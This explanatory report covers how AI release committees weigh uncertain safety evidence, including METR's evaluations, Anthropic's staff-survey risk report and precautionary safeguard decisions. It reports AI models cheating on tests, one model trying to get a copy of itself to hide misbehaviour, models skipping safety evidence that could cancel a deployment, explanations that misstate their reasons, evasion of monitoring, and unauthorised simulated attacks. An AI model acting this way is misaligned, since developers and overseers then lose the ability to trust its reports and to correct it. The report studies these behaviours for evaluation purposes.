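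| Threshold for advising salt | Days with advice to salt | Freezing nights caught | Share of advice that proved unnecessary | Expected daily cost of obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 18 | 68% | $962.50 |
| 20% | 45 | 16 | 64% | $920.00 |
| 30% | 30 | 12 | 60% | $962.50 |
| 40% | 15 | 7 | 53% | $1,137.50 |

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, report that trust rose as unnecessary advice became less common. Slightly reducing the amount of unnecessary advice had no significant effect on compliance or decision quality, but decisions were worse when the share of unnecessary advice was very high or very low. Adding the chance of freezing improved both compliance and decision quality.

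This is evidence against raising a threshold slightly to win people over, but it does not refute Roulston and Smith. Their simplest formula gives a best threshold of 60% for a ratio of 0.20, but the forecast chance of freezing in the experiment never exceeded 51%. The share of unnecessary advice also varied only from 53% to 68%, so most of each adviser's advice was unnecessary.

Release committees work under very different conditions from the students in these experiments. The students made dozens of similar decisions and learned each night whether the roads had frozen. They knew the cost and the penalty, and the stated probabilities were reliable. A committee makes a few decisions a year, may never learn what a safeguard prevented, and may distrust the probability it is given. Its members are also experts who decide as a group. The experiments make it plausible that committees would use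 probabilities better than bare recommendations, but they did not test committees.

### Forecasts that are exactly right

Readers may also prefer forecasts that are worse for them. *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) found in 16 studies that ordinary people care a great deal about the difference between being right and slightly wrong, and less about each further step away from the right answer.

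In one study, 502 online participants watched two statistical models make nine predictions each, then chose one of the models to make a prediction that would set their bonus. The first model was exactly right six times but wrong by 3, 7 and 11 the other three times. The second was never exactly right, and its errors ranged from 1 to 7. The bonus was $1.21 minus one cent for each unit of squared error. 87% of participants chose the first model, even though the bonus averaged about $1.01 with that model and $1.07 with the second.

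These participants gave up only about six cents, and may not have worked out the difference. Another study, of 504 people, limits the finding further. One model was exactly right in two of ten predictions and off by 4 or 8 in the rest, while the other was always off by 1. The average pay was equal, and 92% chose the model that was never exactly right. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, therefore overstated the finding in the title of its press release, *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (2026).

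A preference for forecasts that are sometimes exactly right can stop people from using a good one. Dietvorst had 501 people make 20 predictions alongside a statistical model and then choose whether to rely on the model or themselves for a bonus. The model's average error was 1.00, against 1.77 for the participants. 36% of people relied on the model when it was always wrong by 1, compared with 51% when it was exactly right half the time and wrong by 2 the other half, although its average error and expected pay were the same in both cases.

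A release committee choosing between two evaluation methods might similarly favour the one with more near-perfect predictions, even if it occasionally missed a dangerous capability by a wide margin. This is a guess, because Dietvorst studied laypeople making single-number predictions about things like flowers and flight times. Comparing the methods by the losses their errors would have caused, as a value curve does, would at least show the occasional large misses.

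### Whether AI models ask for the safety report

All these experiments gave the decision-maker the forecast. In practice, someone often has to ask for a report and may decide, like the doctor who stopped testing after receiving AI advice, that it is not worth the cost. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested this with AI models as deployment decision-makers.

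The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model went through 900 invented scenarios, in areas such as healthcare and cybersecurity, five times. In each scenario, the model could deploy a system immediately or inspect the safety evidence first. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Inspecting either deducted 0, 10, 30 or 60 points or risked triggering a mandatory review that could cancel the project. Tafveez also varied the chance that inspection would reveal an issue, the severity of the issue and how easy the evidence was to find.

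Suppose that every issue would cause a failure and that inspection finds every issue. If the chance of an issue is p and inspection reduces earnings by k, deploying immediately earns 100(1 − p) − 150p on average, and inspecting first earns 100(1 − p) − k. Inspecting first therefore earns more on average when k is less than 150p.

| Chance of an issue | Value of inspection before its cost | Costs at which it pays |
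|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 points | 0 or 10 |
| 40% | 60 points | 0, 10 or 30 |
| 70% | 105 points | 0, 10, 30 or 60 |

The next table shows how often each model inspected a report that the scenario offered directly.

| Model | Overall | Negligible severity | High severity | 10% chance of an issue | 70% chance of an issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
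| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | Near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

Severity made a large difference to the models' choices, and probability made a much smaller one. Tafveez finds this notable because the models nearly always justified their choices by comparing expected costs and benefits. But the best response to probability depends on which issues would cause a failure. If only issues of medium or high severity would cause one, a decision-maker maximising its score would inspect only about 25 percentage points more often at a 70% probability than at 10%, averaged over all severities and the four numerical costs. Sonnet's increase was close to that, at 21 percentage points, but GPT-5.5 and o3 responded less.

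In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models inspected every time when inspection deducted no points and created no further duties. When it deducted 60 points, the inspection rate fell to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3. Many of these scenarios were chosen because the models had been sensitive to how the evidence was presented, so the rates do not describe the models' behaviour in general.

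Tafveez also asked whether the models avoided evidence that would oblige them to fix a problem. When inspection deducted no points but could lead to remedial work and cancellation of the deployment, o3 inspected only 40% of the time. Removing the threat of cancellation but keeping the duty to fix problems raised this to 86%, so the threat seems to have mattered more than the duty. When inspection deducted 60 points, mentioning the duty made GPT-5.5 and Opus inspect more often, perhaps because it made inspection look routine.

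Opus inspected most often but was the least likely to halt deployment after inspecting. It halted in 53% of the cases it inspected, partly because many of them involved minor issues. When the finding warranted a halt, every model halted at least 88% of the time.

The models' explanations were an unreliable guide to their choices. Tafveez reran scenarios in which a model had skipped inspection, this time raising the chance of an issue to 70%. Sonnet mentioned the higher chance in more than 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Replacing vague background records with a named report changed between 48% and 80% of selected decisions, but the models often did not mention the report in their explanations.

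The experiment used four models, artificial points and an explicit offer of evidence, so its rates are a poor guide to human committees. But a developer could adapt the method by giving committee members mock evaluation reports that differ in one respect, such as the stated probability, the format or the price of a further test, and comparing their decisions. This would be a better test of what influences them than asking them afterwards.

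## Frontier AI reports with unstable measurements and stable conclusions

Two reports from 2026 reached firm conclusions about AI models even though their main tests had stopped working well. In June, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR's estimates of one measure of the model's ability ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours. It trusted none of them, but still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. In February, Anthropic called the risk of its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research "very low", relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR reviewed Anthropic's report and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the report did not support it.

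Automated AI research worries evaluators because it could speed up AI progress so much that many other risks arrive sooner.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR measures length by how long a person needs for the task, so the horizon is not the time the model spends working. In an earlier evaluation, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 170 software tasks that people, mostly paid contractors, had already attempted. It then fitted a curve to the model's success rate at each length. In its usual form, the curve is

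chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the model has an even chance of success), and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Those figures imply that k is about 0.8, so the model would complete about a quarter of ten-hour tasks.

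METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Fithian (2026) relaxed this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rises almost as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

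Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace skilled workers. He objects that the human times come from a small, biased sample and that the tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledges that all its tasks can be scored automatically and that none involves working with or against other agents.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

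GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon two other ways, once discarding them and once counting them as successes.

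A hypothetical example shows why the choice matters so much. Suppose a model completes 95% of four-hour tasks. On ten 16-hour tasks, it solves four without cheating, gets the right result by cheating on five and fails one. The table gives the results of fitting the curve to its success rates at those two lengths, along with METR's real estimates for Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Invented model's success at 16 hours | Invented model's horizon | Sol's horizon | 95% interval for Sol |
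|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 40% | 14 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 80% | 55 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 90% | 940 hours | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

If the success rate falls below 50% within the range of the tasks, the tasks determine the horizon. Otherwise, the horizon depends on extending the curve to longer tasks that nobody has tested. METR also had no data for several of its most informative long tasks after discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated, which helps explain why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

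None of the three treatments is obviously right. Marking a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could also have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with solving a problem it may only have avoided. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

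Cheating worsened a problem METR already had. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it cannot. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR's 12-hour estimate for the model had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

### What METR's conclusion rested on

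METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach Critical, the higher of OpenAI's two capability thresholds, for AI self-improvement. Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had given METR, supported this conclusion, as did the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

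In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had relied much more on the horizon. Counting that model's cheating as success raised its horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR also projected how far OpenAI's models might advance in six months, and most methods gave an upper limit below 20 hours. It considered even 20 hours too low for catastrophic risk from automated research, which it defined as AI making researchers more than ten times faster. How METR counted cheating therefore did not change its conclusion.

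METR could not have used the same argument to show that Sol was safe. The estimate of 11.3 hours is below 20 hours, but its interval extends to 40, and the other two estimates are far higher. A horizon above 20 hours would not have proved that Sol was dangerous either, because METR had not said what horizon would be dangerous.

The other evidence has weaknesses too. The benchmark scores came from the company whose model METR was assessing. A trend is least useful for detecting a sudden departure from it, and METR had warned in the earlier evaluation that an algorithmic breakthrough or a very large increase in computing power could cause one. Sol's resemblance to existing models is reassuring only if those models cannot automate AI research either, so the conclusion was reasonable but depended on that further judgment.

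### When fewer faults are less reassuring

Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but it did so fairly openly, and OpenAI detected incidents and told METR about them. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it thought OpenAI was therefore more likely to catch worse behaviour too, such as a model seeking power or pretending to share its developer's aims. METR warned that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

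This could happen if the hit rate fell while the false alarm rate stayed the same. Suppose a company's monitoring finds signs of trouble in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. Now suppose that later models are better at hiding, so monitoring catches only 20% of the dangerous ones. A clean result then lowers the odds only to eight-ninths of what they were, so more models would pass, but passing would be very weak evidence of safety.

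Some of Sol's behaviour supports this worry. OpenAI reported that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR saw it reasoning about the test environment. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* adds that Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, found that Sol was much less likely than its predecessor to say that it was being tested. Sol may have noticed the tests less often, or noticed them without saying so.

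METR's argument could become impossible to refute if evaluators took visible faults as evidence that monitoring works and a lack of visible faults as evidence that models were hiding them. Evaluators can avoid this by testing the monitoring separately. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. If monitoring caught most deliberate attempts to evade it, a fall in visible faults would be more reassuring.

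### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assessed four kinds of catastrophic risk. For automated research, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and that the risk was therefore very low. It relied on five kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems from a public benchmark | Solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 |
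| First internal set of AI research tests | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal set of AI research tests | Scored 0.613, above the rule-out threshold of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | "None of the participants believed" that it met the threshold |
| Tracking the pace of improvement | Progress roughly steady, but with low confidence |

The first set of research tests was saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. The person who designed the tests judged that a score below 0.6 on the second set would rule out the model being equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher, which did not prove that it was equivalent but meant that the tests could no longer rule that out.

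Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey. It asked staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software, and whether the probability of this was above 50%. Staff said the model could not manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and lacked the organisational knowledge needed to set priorities.

### What METR found wrong

In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR called a problem "significant" if it created real uncertainty about a claim, and "critical" if it made METR disagree with the main conclusion. It found no critical problems. Its two versions of the review list these:

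| Problem | METR's rating | Which version |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer was "below 50%" | Significant | Both |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | Both |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant | Both |
| No argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant | Both |
| A missing answer counted as a "no" | Significant | Original only |
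| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Both |
| The title and wording could encourage low estimates | Minor | Both |
| Anthropic questioned only staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor | Both |
| The report left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements | Minor | Original only |

The survey's answer options had a basic flaw. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the model could replace a researcher had to give the same answer as someone who thought there was a 49% chance. Surveying 1,600 people would have measured staff opinion much more precisely, but Anthropic still could not have told whether staff thought the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

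Five of the 16 people did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been considering a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR said it would be more accurate to report that 15 had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not directly answered.

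If the 16 were a random sample of staff, five positive answers would be compatible with about 14% to 56% of all staff thinking that the model met the threshold. Zero positive answers would be compatible with up to about 17%. The follow-up may have corrected misunderstandings, and METR saw no sign that it put strong pressure on staff, but METR received only summaries of those conversations. Anthropic also did not follow up with people who gave reassuring answers, so any mistakes in those answers would have remained.

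METR also doubted that staff could judge the model well. In earlier trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, it had found people's answers to similar survey questions unreliable. More staff and better questions would not completely solve this problem.

METR was also uncertain whether ruling out full automation of research was enough to call the risk low. A model could run all the experiments while people still chose the direction of research, and progress might become much faster without full automation. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover models that "dramatically accelerate" research as well as those that fully automate it, but its argument dealt mainly with full automation.

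### Why METR still accepted the conclusion

METR said that if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but not sufficient.

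Much of this outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic published its report in February. METR began its review on 6 March and gave Anthropic two final versions on 27 April. The months of safe use make it more likely that Anthropic was right, but they cannot show that its evidence was good enough at the time. If a committee judged its methods only by how releases turned out, it would learn to trust a weak survey because the model happened to be harmless.

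The two versions of the review reach the same verdict. The updated version leaves out two problems because METR expected Anthropic to fix them by reporting the missing answer and adding the word "modest". METR recommended that people read the original, which covers the report as first issued. Reporting the missing answer would make the report more accurate, but METR would still consider its evidence inadequate.

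It is unclear whether Anthropic published these corrections. It did revise a different February conclusion in its next Risk Report, in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had overlooked contractors' access to models without bioweapon filters. This new information led Anthropic to raise its assessment of the February risk from very low to low, although it found no clearly concerning misuse.

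### Whether a better measurement would have changed anything

A conclusion can be right even if the report does not support it, and better support may not change the decision. Whether the measurement is worth improving depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning a result before making the decision.

Suppose a release committee thinks there is a 2% chance that a model can automate AI research. Releasing such a model would cause £1,000 million of harm, and delaying any model would cost £50 million. Without further tests, the committee should release the model, because the expected loss is only £20 million. A perfect test would let it delay only a dangerous model, reducing the expected loss to £1 million. The test would be worth up to £19 million, even though it would probably confirm the original decision. But a test that could only show whether the horizon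 was 11 or 40 hours would be worth nothing if the committee would release the model either way.

A more precise estimate near 11 hours for Sol would probably not have changed METR's conclusion. A trustworthy estimate of 270 hours would have contradicted the other evidence, and METR would have had to reconsider. METR could reach its conclusion without choosing among the three estimates only because it had other reasons to think that Sol was close to existing models.

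A better survey could have changed Anthropic's rating for Opus 4.6. If most staff had put the chance at 30%, "very low" would have been hard to defend. It is less clear what Anthropic would have done differently. The section on automated research says that the company's reports would need to be more comprehensive if it became less confident about the model's limits. It also says the company hoped to strengthen safeguards as models became more capable, but not what survey result would have led it to restrict a model already on sale.

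METR's newer work at Anthropic concerns a measurement much closer to a threshold. According to hugobowne's *Autonomy Threat Models*, Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, would cross Anthropic's threshold if it could replace the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said in August that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

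On 5 November, METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. Applying that share to the extra speed suggests that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, with a range of roughly 1.4 to 2.4. That range includes a doubling, so a more precise measurement could determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

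People already disagree about what the result means. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress. As a precaution, a developer can also treat a threshold as crossed without waiting for a precise number.

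Staff surveys were again unreliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### Replacing saturated tests

New tests can restore some of the lost information. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents a new round of METR's evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The older software tasks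 hardly tested these abilities, so the new results could be more informative about full automation than a more precise time horizon estimate.

METR has also tried a measure without a fixed maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI is cheaper. METR tested six models on a public project to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People working on the project spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. A developer could compare a model's expenditure horizon with its own research budget, though this experiment covered only one project, which people had already improved many times.

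### What confidentiality means for readers

METR could not publish its evaluation of Sol without approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

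Anthropic could veto METR's review of its Risk Report, but it did not use the veto or remove anything, and the review was critical. Even an unused veto can make published reviews harder to interpret. If a developer blocked the four harshest of ten reviews, readers would see six favourable ones and might think nobody had found serious problems. Anthropic reduced this danger by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

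Money is a less direct concern. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. METR needs that access to continue its work.

Even without a veto, a company can make a report harder to check by removing evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was left out at the companies' request. For the November report, however, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were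 commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but a company deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's models then has to trust METR's judgment, whereas a regulator with access to the full report could examine the evidence itself.

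## Releases decided as a precaution and a release stopped by tests

When a developer cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, it can apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution, without claiming that the model has crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI has since done it for several models. In such cases, a more precise test would change the safeguards only if it could rule the capability out.

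OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after its own tests went badly.

### What it takes to rule a capability out

Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a new model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. A filter costs £3 million, and releasing a capable model without one would cost £60 million, so the cost-loss ratio is 5%. The developer should add the filter unless a test lowers the evaluators' estimate below 5%.

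One available test flags 70% of capable models and 10% of the others. A flag would raise the chance that a model is capable to 75%, and a clean result would lower it to 12.5%. Both figures are above 5%, so the test cannot change the decision. If the evaluators could raise the 70% to 95%, a clean result would lower the chance to 2.3%, and the developer could leave the filter off. The improved test would save about £1 million per model on average, not counting the cost of the test itself.

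If the false alarm rate stayed at 10%, the test would have to catch more than about 89% of capable models before a clean result could justify leaving the filter off. If the harm were great enough to make the ratio 0.1%, the test would have to catch about 99.8%.

Adding more questions may not raise the hit rate, because evaluators can also miss a capability by failing to draw it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. More questions under the original conditions would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

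Barnett and Thiergart consider this a fundamental limit of current methods. But a release committee needs only a probability below its ratio, not certainty, and developers do sometimes conclude that a model lacks a capability. The difficulty is greatest for catastrophic harms with cheap safeguards, where the ratio is very low.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The ASL-3 safeguards included tighter security against theft of the model and classifiers that block help with biological weapons. A model needed these safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

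In Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company wrote that it "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" for Opus 4, and described the safeguards as a "precautionary, provisional action". It kept Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, at ASL-2. These were some of the results:

| Test | Anthropic's thresholds | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to people without the model | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
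| First virology task | Below 0.50 rules ASL-3 out; above 0.80 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Second virology task | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, compared with 63% for those who also had Opus 4. The resulting ratio was within Anthropic's acceptable limit, but the company thought it was too close to rule out ASL-3.

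That caution was reasonable, because both averages had a margin of 13 percentage points. If both were wrong by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Such a large combined error is unlikely, but the trial was clearly too small to separate an acceptable model from a dangerous one. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives a range of 0.8 to 4.4, so the trial alone could not clear that model either. Sonnet 4's virology scores were also in a middle range where Anthropic's rules required more evaluation. Anthropic relied partly on outside biosecurity specialists, who found Sonnet 4 clearly less capable than Opus 4.

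Reassuring test results were unlikely to change the safeguards for Opus 4 at launch. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger ASL-3 protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start improving them in use. A very bad result could still have mattered, because Anthropic also had to rule out the need for the stricter ASL-4 safeguards.

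Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model, and said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the weaker protections were sufficient. It expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests and require a moderate amount of extra computing. If those drawbacks were small compared with the possible harm, only very strong evidence could have justified removing the safeguards.

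### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

ChatGPT agent can browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, says the company treated the model as High in biology and chemistry although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave the press the same explanation.

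The test results were mixed. On ten hard biology questions that required searching the scientific literature, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. The agent did no better than earlier models at solving problems in virology experiments, and it was worse than experts at correcting laboratory protocols. Seven outside experts rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10, but they found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside analysis of the system card, concluded that the model performed much like o3.

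OpenAI justified the new classification by looking at several models together. Its earlier models were already close to High, and a series of small improvements could take a model over the threshold even if none looked important by itself. Suppose three successive models have a 2%, 4% and 6% chance of being dangerous. Each seems only slightly riskier than the last, but a developer whose ratio is 5% should add safeguards to the third.

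A finding that ChatGPT agent was no better than o3 would therefore not have ruled out High, because o3 might have been close to High too. Much weaker results on every test might have ruled it out, but OpenAI did not specify which combination of scores would have been low enough.

OpenAI described the precaution in almost the same words for GPT-5's reasoning model in August 2025, and by February 2026 it was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology. Adding an existing filter to the next model probably costs less than building the first one, which lowers the ratio and makes it even harder for a test to change the decision.

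### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

Test results had a larger role in OpenAI's first High classification for cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, the company again said that it lacked definitive evidence but "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model had reached the threshold. A model reaches High if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

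OpenAI used three tests and set a threshold for each. A model had to pass all three to be High, but passing them did not prove that it was. Earlier models had failed at least one test, and OpenAI's leadership had decided, after reviewing these results and other evidence, that the models were not High. A failure by GPT-5.3-Codex could therefore have led to a different classification.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
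|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | Similar | Similar |
| CVE-Bench, finding and exploiting flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, whole attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI had judged that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, did not reach High, and later explained that the model was not consistent enough. OpenAI tested consistency with CVE-Bench, running 34 challenges three times each. The gap between the two models' scores, 87% and 90%, is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be chance. If the judgment about consistency depended mainly on this test, more attempts would have been worthwhile, because both models may have been close to the threshold. The improvement on Cyber Range was larger, but it came from only 15 scenarios.

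Some outside evidence was more reassuring. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. OpenAI still could not rule out High, which fits Barnett and Thiergart's argument that failing a test is weak evidence of inability. OpenAI had predicted in the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that models would reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future".

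OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the result more firmly than the system card did. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. The difference does not affect the safeguards, but neither statement gives a probability, and a company deciding whether to give the model access to its network might care whether OpenAI thinks the chance that it has reached "high" is 20% or 90%.

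### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it classified the model as Critical. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* dates the announcement to 3 September. According to Mint, OpenAI said the model, with suitable tools and access, could find new vulnerabilities and develop ways to attack secure systems without a person directing each step.

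Mint gives no scores for this finding, so readers cannot tell which result determined the classification or how close the model came to a lower one. It reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. But that result mainly concerns whether Astra stays within its instructions, and a model that never attempts a Critical attack without permission could still be capable of one.

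OpenAI had already tightened its controls on Astra in August, so the definite classification probably changed less than it might seem. A result that ruled out Critical would have been more useful, because OpenAI could then have considered relaxing those controls.

### Anthropic's move to overall risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy it had used for Opus 4. The new version gives less weight to capability thresholds and more to reports on overall risk, such as the Risk Report that METR reviewed. Under the old policy, Anthropic mainly had to determine whether a model had crossed a threshold that required particular safeguards. A risk report instead assesses how likely serious harm is, given the model's abilities and safeguards.

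The argument for the change is that thresholds can seem more precise than they are. The limit in the Opus 4 planning trial was 2.8, but the measurement was too imprecise to show whether the model was above or below it, and Anthropic did not treat a result below the limit as decisive. The company had also acknowledged in the system card that a written planning exercise was a much weaker test than a real attempt. For AI research, it said there was no "bright line" at which the models' abilities became concerning.

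A risk report can also cover dangers that a capability test would miss. For example, Anthropic raised its February risk estimate because contractors had access to unfiltered models, even though the models were no more capable than before.

The argument against the change is that it weakens the commitment. If a company says in advance that a score above 0.80 requires a filter, outsiders can check whether it added one. A company that promises only to weigh all the evidence can more easily reach a conclusion that lets it launch on schedule, and it can base a "very low" rating on evidence as weak as Anthropic's staff survey.

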